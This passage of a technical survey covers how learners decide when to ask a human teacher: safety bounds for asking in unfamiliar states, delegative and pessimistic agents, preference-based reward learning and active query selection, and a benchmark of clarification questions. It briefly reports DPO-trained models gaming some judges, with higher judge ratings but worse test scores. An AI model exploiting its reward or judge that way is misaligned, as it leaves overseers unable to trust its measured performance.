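The construction works because the teacher's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the learner knows a *policy class*, a set of rules that includes the teacher's, and that this class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the situations can force on the best possible learner. A finite *VC dimension* is also sufficient if the situations are spread out enough.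 The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. The class of rules that say "yes" above some threshold, for example, has a VC dimension of 1. An adversary who picks exact points can still force endless mistakes near the unknown threshold, but not if it can only choose a fairly broad range from which each point is drawn at random.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy and keeps mistakes rare by reducing the weights of policies that disagree with the teacher's answers. It asks some questions at random times, only to improve these weights. It also asks when its chosen policy proposes an action that the teacher hasn't demonstrated in any sufficiently similar situation. When the learner acts alone, it may therefore still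 choose differently from the teacher, but the teacher took the same action in a similar situation, so the mistake can't be very dangerous.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

A household robot could avoid catastrophe by standing still all day, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues wanted a learner that also collects reward, in a world where its actions affect what happens next and it never gets a second attempt. They achieved this through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

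**Learning from a sample of answers.** The first reduction starts with a learner that makes few mistakes when it hears the right answer after every step. The reduction queries the teacher on a random sample of about k of the T steps and trains the learner only on that sample. If the learner would make at most R mistakes on k steps with full feedback, it makes at most (T/k) × R mistakes on average over the whole run. For a class with Littlestone dimension 5, R is 5 however long the run is. With a million steps and 100,000 queries, the bound is 10 × 5 = 50 mistakes.

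**Asking when the situation is unfamiliar.** The second reduction adds the safety questions. The learner follows the method above, but asks for help if it has not seen the teacher take the proposed action in any situation within distance ε of the current one. Each of the 50 mistakes then adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe, so with L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the total is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05.

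The extra questions have to cover the space of situations, so their number grows in proportion to the number of actions times (D/ε)^n, where D is the largest distance between situations the learner meets and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With two actions and D = 1, this is 2,000 questions for one feature, ignoring constant factors. For two features it is two million, which is more than the number of steps.

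**Collecting reward.** The third reduction doesn't change the algorithm. It splits the learner's shortfall in reward into two parts:

- how much worse off the learner is for having reached different states from the ones the teacher would have reached, if the teacher's actions were taken in both;
- how much worse the learner's actions are than the teacher's in the states it did reach.

The learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the bound from the second reduction holds for every definition that fits the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that capture drifting away from where the teacher would have gone. This rules out the robot staying in the doorway, since its owner would have moved on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong turn loses at most 1 for each remaining step, so the total shortfall is at most T + 1 times the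 bound on catastrophe. In the example, that is 0.05 × 1,000,001, or about 50,000 points out of a possible million. As T grows, the bound on catastrophe shrinks, and so does the average shortfall.

This was the first such guarantee for a world with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. It requires local generalization to hold for the effects of actions too, meaning that what the teacher did in a similar state must lead to nearly the same results in the current state.

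### How much the guarantee promises

If k and ε are set to balance regret against queries, the theorem bounds total regret by a constant times

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

where d is the VC dimension and σ, at most 1, measures how spread out the situations are. The number of queries has the same power of T, multiplied by (d + 1/σ + D^n). The power is less than 1, so both averages tend to zero, but the speed depends heavily on n. The table gives the bounds for a million steps, in the favourable case where L, d, σ, D and the unstated constants are all 1.

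| Dimensions (n) | Average regret from the power of T alone | Average regret from the full bound | Bound on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 7.9 | 1,600,000 |

Average regret can't exceed 1, and a learner can't ask more than a million questions in a million steps, so both bounds are uninformative in ten dimensions. The regret bound falls below 1 only after more than 10^44 steps. The bound is better for a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, because the logarithm drops out and leaves 0.53 × L × d, but it is still informative only if L × d is below about 1.9. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good description of the scene might need far fewer.

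These are worst-case upper limits, so a real learner might do much better. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded examples would help, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. For now, the theorem shows that a learner can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient, but it is little help in estimating how many questions a particular robot would need.

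### Teachers who are safe but not skilful

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the teacher, whose policy may be far from the best. Their learner never uses rewards, so it cannot find out that another action would be better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures regret against the best possible policy instead. The learner sees its rewards, and at any step it can delegate by letting the teacher choose the action and watching what happens.

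Kosoy's teacher has to be "ε-sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state they have a probability above ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. (This ε is unrelated to the distance above.) This is easy to satisfy if nothing in the environment is dangerous. For example, a teacher who chooses at random among ten harmless actions qualifies with ε = 0.05. The earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that a previous version, in which only the teacher could see the reward, needed a teacher whose most likely action was always the best one.

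The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the teacher. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it delegates to the teacher.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner has two hypotheses, one that the teacher would never press the left button and the other that they would never press the right. Neither button passes the check, so the learner delegates. The teacher presses left, which eliminates the first hypothesis, and the learner needs no more help. If several buttons had been safe, the learner could have compared their rewards and found a better one than the teacher usually chose.

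Kosoy proved that regret per step tends to zero as the learner looks further ahead, while the number of delegations grows slowly. Looking 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on delegations by about ten. However, the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by at least 1,000. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions.

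### Pessimism about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated environments, in which the learner may never see the same state twice. The agent assigns a probability to each of countless models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one of the teacher at random according to its beliefs. It hands control to the teacher if the teacher model would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

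Pessimism protects the agent even from disasters nobody has described to it. For any event that has never happened, such as flooding the kitchen, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the kitchen floods and then predicts zero reward forever. While the kitchen stays dry, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that floods the kitchen has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or lets the teacher choose.

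The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the model that predicts doom. If that initial probability is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. The bound also applies to harmless and welcome new events, because the agent can't tell them apart from disasters. It covers only the first occurrence, so if the teacher floods the kitchen once, the theorem no longer limits the probability that the agent will flood it again.

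The teacher can follow almost any fixed policy, as long as the agent's models include it, but preventing a disaster requires a teacher who wouldn't cause it. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the teacher, and its probability of asking for help tends to zero. It can also do better, as in an example where choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the teacher chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But they give no limit on how long any of this takes, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

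### Copying with fewer and fewer questions

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the reward and applies the same caution to copying. Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Because these probabilities are underestimates, they usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the teacher.

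Suppose one model of the owner gives a 90% probability to taking the detour round the carpet and 10% to crossing it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each route, so it takes the detour with probability 60%, crosses with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%. It asks less often as the owner's answers bring the models into agreement. This happens even if two teachers have different habits or one teacher varies, because the models can agree on how often each route is taken. If every model gives each route 50%, the imitator stops asking.

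Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features and quits if the recommendations clearly don't fit it. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client wanted a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

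The theorem behind the method limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over the imitator's lifetime. With this test's settings, and assuming that all the models start equally likely, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. An imitator that asked at every step would reach only 32,768, so the theorem doesn't explain the small number of questions in the test. A second theorem shows that events very unlikely when the teacher acts stay unlikely when the imitator does, but this bound is also weak. For extremely rare events, squaring the probability under the teacher, say from 10^(−50) to 10^(−100), makes the bound only about eight times smaller.

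| Method | What the teacher must be like | Can the learner surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in unfamiliar states | Follows a rule from a known, learnable class; almost always safe if the learner is to be safe | Not by design; it never uses rewards |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never takes a fatal action; sometimes takes the best one | Yes, it approaches the best policy |
| Pessimistic agent | Appears among the agent's models; wouldn't cause the disaster | Yes, but the guarantee is only to match the teacher |
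| Cautious imitator | Appears among the imitator's models; rarely causes bad events | No, it has no reward to pursue |

### When the teacher is wrong

All four methods pass on the teacher's fatal mistakes. If a teacher has a 90% chance of getting through a run safely, the chance for Plaut and colleagues' learner also approaches 90%. They suggest that it may be better not to use the system if no nearly safe teacher exists. Kosoy's learner is more fragile. If the teacher even once takes an action that they would never take under the true hypothesis, the learner discards that hypothesis and may then treat the action as safe.

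One defence of these methods is that they need the teacher only to act safely, not to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who intervenes to stop bad actions may fail to recognise a complicated sequence that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. For example, someone who has never mixed two cleaning products may not know that the mixture is poisonous. They might approve a robot's plan to mix them, but the robot could safely copy how they clean. Systems that learn to predict a person's vetoes depend on that person recognising such dangers.

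### When a new situation looks familiar

A learner that fails to notice a new situation won't ask about it. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner measures distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Practical detectors are far from perfect. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based only on size would be small even though the two cases were very different.

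The bound can still hold formally in this case, but it becomes looser. If the teacher's action in one situation would be certain to be fatal in another only 0.01 away, L must be at least 100, which makes the bound on regret 100 times larger. Plaut and colleagues reply that the learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not a perfect description of the world or the value of L. They consider finding that distance an easier problem, though still a hard one.

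The other methods don't measure distance, but they require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person is exactly right. Like an ensemble, the imitator misses a mistake that all its models share.

### When the answer comes too late

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees the state, decides whether to ask, and hears the answer before it acts, and the state does not change while it waits. Only its random questions could be answered after it acts, because the first reduction works even with late answers. But a car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at speed may have a second to act, and its driver may need several seconds to understand the question.

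One response is to have the learner do nothing until help arrives. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that must stay safe without a teacher. At each step it can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be worthwhile in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 1. Committing at a distance of 0.2 then earns at least 0.3, but at a distance of 3 it could lose 2.5.

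Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops committing in any part of that region where results show that committing does harm. If situations come independently from a fixed source, the algorithm's average regret tends to zero. By contrast, a learner that commits on its first step whatever the situation can have infinite expected regret. Abstaining teaches the learner nothing about what would have happened, so if every situation is far from the familiar one, it has no safe way to begin, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero.

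The method also depends on abstaining being safe. The household robot can wait in the doorway until its owner comes home. A car in the fast lane or a robot halfway through an operation can't safely stop, so it has to ask while there is still time to wait for the answer.

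## Learning from comparisons and choosing which ones to request

When a learner practises in a simulator, or drafts text that nobody has acted on yet, its mistakes do no lasting harm and the teacher's answer can wait. The main concern is then how much the learner gains from each answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips, and trained the agent on the rewards the model predicted. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, on tasks much more complex than any previously taught from human feedback. Chatbot developers later adopted the same basic design.

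### Three processes and a backflip

The system runs three processes side by side, and none of them waits for the others:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The system discards pairs that the person declines.
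3. The system retrains the reward model on all the answers so far.

The reward model predicts choices by applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the summed reward of each clip, but it also includes a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. If the summed rewards differ by 6, the plain rule gives the wrong choice a probability of 0.2%, so a single mistake would change the learned rewards a lot. With the 10% allowance, the probability is 5%.

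The system trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their rescaled outputs. The system also uses the three models to choose its questions. It draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each model predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent. With 700 answers from people, which took less than an hour at three to five seconds each, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for the steps that lead up to success.

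Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, the agents improved a lot on most of them, but in Qbert they never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

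The method was meant for goals that nobody knows how to write down as a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned in under an hour, from 900 comparisons, to do backflips and land upright each time. A two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from another 800. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well an outsider would have taught the same behaviors.

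In another of their tests, the system collected all its answers at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on in the same pattern. The early clips had shown only an untrained agent's behavior, and the reward model had learned only part of what mattered. DAgger keeps collecting labels throughout training for a similar reason.

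In the other test, the system chose its pairs at random, and on some tasks this worked better than choosing by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation and thought a learner should ideally choose by the value of information. They also calculated that reducing the number of human answers further would save little money, since training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and the five hours of human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

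### What makes a comparison worth requesting

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a simple measure of disagreement among reward models. If a fraction p of the models score the first of two clips higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the models are evenly split.

However, reward models can split their vote whether their predictions differ greatly or only slightly. Suppose there are two models. For one pair of clips, one model gives the first clip a 90% chance of being the person's choice and the other gives it 10%. For another pair, the chances are 55% and 45%. The vote is split for both pairs, so the disagreement is 0.25 for each. Yet the person's answer will strongly favour one model over the other for the first pair, and will hardly distinguish them for the second, where both predictions are close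 to 50%.

Choosing by *expected information* separates the two cases. The learner computes

information = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions,

with uncertainty measured in bits. The averaged prediction is 50% for both pairs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For the first pair each model alone has 0.47 bits, so the answer is worth 0.53 bits. For the second pair each has 0.993 bits, and the answer is worth 0.007.

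Bıyık and colleagues proposed this rule for robots in 2020, in a paper about asking easy questions. An earlier rule was to pick the comparison that would eliminate the most candidate rewards. According to Lindner and colleagues, Bıyık's group argued that choosing by information takes fewer questions and makes them easier to answer. This is because the subtracted term is large when the person would find it hard to choose even if the learner knew their tastes exactly, so near-identical clips score badly.

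An easy and informative question can still be about something that no decision depends on, such as the cherry that the food-collecting robot picks up on both of the routes worth considering. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues built around this example, chooses a question in two steps:

- The learner draws several plausible reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. Among these policies it picks the two whose difference in total reward it is most unsure about.
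- It asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference.

Suppose one route collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. Ignoring discounting, the cherry's reward cancels out, so the difference between the routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's. If the robot's uncertainty about each item's reward is independent and has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry doesn't change it. If the robot can ask for comparisons, one reliable answer to "apple or corn?" is enough to show which route is better.

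IDRL chooses questions that help the learner estimate the difference in reward between policies. Lindner and colleagues also considered having the learner ask whatever would best identify the optimal policy, but this can waste questions on telling apart policies that are almost equally good. In simulated driving and robot control, IDRL matched or outperformed earlier methods with significantly fewer questions. It needs more computation because the learner has to keep finding good policies for rewards that may turn out to be wrong.

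Theory also suggests that a few questions can be enough. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, study a learner that first explores without any reward, then asks a teacher whether particular actions were good or bad. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions it needs grows with the length of the task and the square of the complexity of the teacher's judgements, but not with the complexity of the environment or the precision required of the policy. This works because the reward is either 0 or 1, so once the learner knows whether an action is good or bad, it knows the exact reward. The result also requires the teacher to be right clearly more than half the time on every action.

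### How much better than chance?

Choosing questions at random takes no extra computation and gives a varied sample, so it is a strong baseline. Shin and colleagues compared it with active rules on 16 tasks in which the learner had only recorded behaviour to work with. Choosing by the disagreement of an ensemble led to a better policy than random choice on 14 tasks, and choosing by expected information did so on 10. The benefit of a selection rule depends on how well the learner estimates its uncertainty. When they replaced the ensemble with a substitute that needs less computation, one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off, disagreement beat random choice on only four tasks.

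Even the better result calls for caution, because each score is an average of three runs. Many of the tasks also can't be used to judge whether the questions were well chosen. Their recorded behaviour was already good, so a reward of zero everywhere produced a policy about as good as the true reward did. Ensemble disagreement did best on four of the five tasks where the reward clearly mattered.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster way to track a reward model's uncertainty than training an ensemble of several copies. The method uses one network and tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary. After each answer, it updates its estimates with a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings. On 12 control tasks with 60 simulated answers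 each, it predicted further choices as well as or better than four existing methods and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble.

Zhou and Biyik also tried several selection rules with all five methods. Expected information was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice every time. Shin and colleagues had found disagreement more dependable, but they scored the final policies, whereas Zhou and Biyik scored predictions of the teacher's choices. This difference matters because the policies trained on the five methods' reward models were about equally good. Zhou and Biyik also used networks that were tiny compared with language models, and they don't know whether the approach would work with larger ones.

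### Comparisons between texts

For language models, the teacher usually compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can train a reward model on these comparisons, or do without one by using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself so that preferred responses become more probable relative to rejected ones.

Some studies report needing far fewer labels. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, requested a label only when the model was unsure which response the person would prefer, and otherwise trained on the model's own guess. With about half the labels, their model scored 0.35% higher on standard benchmarks than one trained by ordinary DPO on all the labels. This shows that many of the labels were redundant, but a comparison with full labelling can't show how much it mattered which half was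 chosen.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, made a broader comparison of rules for selecting which responses to compare. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models from 12 families wrote a response. An ensemble estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two of the 30, and a large language model judged which was better. The ensemble then trained on the new judgements before the next batch. To compare the rules, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once by DPO and once as a reward model.

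| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, assuming the large one is better | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
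| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Widest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The gains are on scales from 0 to 1, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 after DPO, or 0.02 for reward models, as noise. They devised the DRTS and DeltaUCB rules themselves. DeltaUCB selects the two responses whose quality could differ most. Suppose the estimated qualities of three responses are 5 ± 1, 1 ± 1 and 2 ± 3. The gap between the first two could be 6 − 0 = 6, but the gap between the first and third could be 6 − (−1) = 7, so DeltaUCB selects the first and third. InfoMax would select the second and third, because their order is the least certain.

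Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by either of the new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the standard recipe for this dataset, or by the older rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection.

The saving came from contrast between a good response and a poor one, which gives the model a clear example to learn from. Asking about the most uncertain pair, as active learning would suggest, did worse than chance after DPO, and rules designed to find the best response kept comparing two strong ones. Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one needed no judge and came out slightly ahead after DPO, but it made a poor reward model and dropped sharply under two other training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues' rules did well throughout. They save judgements but not computing,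 because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite: ask about near-ties. Their learner must work out which response people prefer in every pair of a fixed collection. It estimates the gap in quality for each pair, with a margin of error, and requests the pair for which

margin of error − size of the estimated gap

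is largest. If one gap is 3 ± 2 and another is 0.2 ± 0.8, the first is more uncertain but certainly positive, so the learner already knows the order. The second could go either way, and that is the one to ask about.

Their simplest example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A learner that always asks about the pair with the widest margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them. A learner that follows the rule above stops asking about a pair once its order is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a more elaborate version of the method, Zhao and Jun proved that the main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the least any method could need, as long as no preference is too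 lopsided.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's public dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using random selection or four other rules. One of those rules considered only how close a pair was to a tie, and its models improved slowly at first. Another considered only how wide the margin of error was, and its models stalled later. The simple rule's reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The tests trained only the last layer of the reward model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the chatbot trained on it.

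The conflict with Melikidze and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the best pairs to ask about depend on the goal. If the goal is to order every pair correctly, the learner should ask about near-ties, where it is most likely to be wrong. But a model that learns to write from the pairs needs examples of what to do and what to avoid, which two nearly equal responses don't provide.

### Why the gains sometimes vanish

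Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection had little or no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with a form of DPO in which the model generates its own responses during training. The active rule chose the prompts on which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in quality as estimated by the model itself. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original, and the finding held whether the judge was a small reward model or a version of GPT-5. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection.

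Active selection did help limit the damage that training against some judges could do. A damaged model did much worse on standard tests even while the judge rated its responses higher. Gemma-2B was especially prone to this. With random pairs and one such judge, it lost 9.6 percentage points on average, and results varied hugely between runs. With active selection, its score hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

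Wide gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues a lot but Oh and colleagues only a little, and one likely reason is the candidate responses each group used. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, so a good rule has a wide range to choose from. A single model's responses to one prompt are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suspect that almost any pair of them is useful for training that model.

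Which model estimates the gap also matters. *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that as a model's estimates improve, the pairs with the widest estimated gaps are increasingly ones it would already get right, so it learns little from them. In the paper's experiment with two models and three sets of training pairs, the best set for one model was the worst for the other. *ActiveDPO* also predicts that all selection methods will perform alike when the labels are very noisy. A selection rule that does best in one study may therefore fail with another model or less careful teachers, and a developer can only find out by comparing it with random selection.

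How much any of this is worth depends on the cost of a label. A language model judge answers quickly and cheaply, so using twenty times the computing to request fewer labels isn't worthwhile. It could be worthwhile if the labels come from doctors and the rule really does halve the number needed.

### Whom to ask

The discussion so far has assumed one teacher. In practice, developers collect comparisons from many people, who differ in skill and in what they charge. In 2008, Donmez and Carbonell introduced the term *proactive learning* for the problem of choosing both the question and the teacher when some teachers may refuse to answer, make mistakes or charge more for hard cases.

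Suppose the learner has no idea which of two clips is better. An answer from a passer-by who is right 70% of the time removes 0.12 bits of its uncertainty, while an answer from an expert who is right 95% of the time removes 0.71 bits, about six times as much. The majority answer from five passers-by is still right only 84% of the time, and that assumes they make their mistakes independently.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the learner knows how reliable each teacher is, as measured by β in the noisily rational model. The learner picks a teacher, asks for a comparison, updates its reward model and repeats. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds prices and a reason to stop asking. At each step, the agent either chooses an option and receives a reward whose size it can't see, or pays a teacher to compare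 two items.

In one example, an agent recommends conferences to a reader who values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1. The agent can ask any of three professors to compare types of paper for free, and their β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Asked to choose between applications and theory, the first professor picks applications 50% of the time, the second 52% and the third practically always. The agent should ask the third, and then recommend the conference with the most application papers.

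But a less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. Suppose one conference has only benchmark papers, and another has half applications and half theory, for an average value of 4.5. The first is better if benchmark papers are worth 5, and the second is better if they are worth 3. The professor with β = 50 ranks the three types in the same order in both cases, so no number of answers would show which conference is better. A professor with β = 0.5 would prefer benchmarks to theory 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. After enough answers, the agent could tell the two cases apart by how often this professor mistakenly chooses theory.

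Freedman and colleagues' agent plans several steps ahead by simulating sequences of questions, answers and choices. In the conference task, it did better than agents that asked questions only during a fixed initial period, and a version that chose which teacher to ask did better than one that chose only when to ask. The agent can also estimate β from a sample of each teacher's answers. These results come from problems small enough for the agent to update its beliefs exactly, which is impossible for a large reward model.

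Their agent also assumes that when teachers disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known language-model projects, labellers and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements may come from carelessness, but others may reflect real differences in taste or values, which paying for a more reliable teacher won't resolve.

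A learner taught by a crowd usually has to work out which trainers are reliable as it learns. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends policy shaping to this case. The learner alternates between estimating which actions are probably right, given how reliable each trainer seems, and estimating how reliable each trainer is, given those actions. A trainer who is wrong 80% of the time becomes as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, because the learner can reverse the first trainer's answers. In tests with simulated trainers, including three small games and blood sugar control in diabetes, agents that asked about their most uncertain actions learned faster on most tasks.

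The learner has no correct answers to check trainers against, so it estimates their reliability partly from how much they agree with one another and partly from its own experience of the task. If nine out of ten trainers misread an instruction in the same way and the learner's experience doesn't contradict them, it will trust those nine and rate the one who read it correctly as less reliable.

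## Asking what an instruction meant

A language model can learn from comparisons what people generally like in a report, but not whether the manager who has just asked for a quarterly report means calendar quarters or the company's financial quarters. The model could write either version, but only the manager knows which one to write.

A *clarification question* asks the person who set a task what their instruction meant. It differs from a request for skill, such as a robot's call for help with a drawer it can't open, where the teacher may have to demonstrate or take over. It also differs from a request for permission, such as an agent asking whether it may delete a folder. An agent that needs clarification could do the job correctly on its own with one more sentence of information. It can usually finish without asking, but the result may be wrong and still look complete.

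### Tasks with facts removed

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether language-model agents notice such gaps. HiL-Bench, which they released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent changes the code of a real software project, and in the other half it writes a query that extracts an answer from a database. Specialists rewrote each task so that it had three to five gaps, 1,131 in all:

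- **Missing information (42%).** A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A query must cover countries in the Middle East, and people differ on which ones those are.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, such as three retries. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the facts.

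Many gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

The agent puts its questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets an answer to at most one of them.

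The benchmark scores questions by *precision*, the share that target a gap, and *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
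|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
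| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

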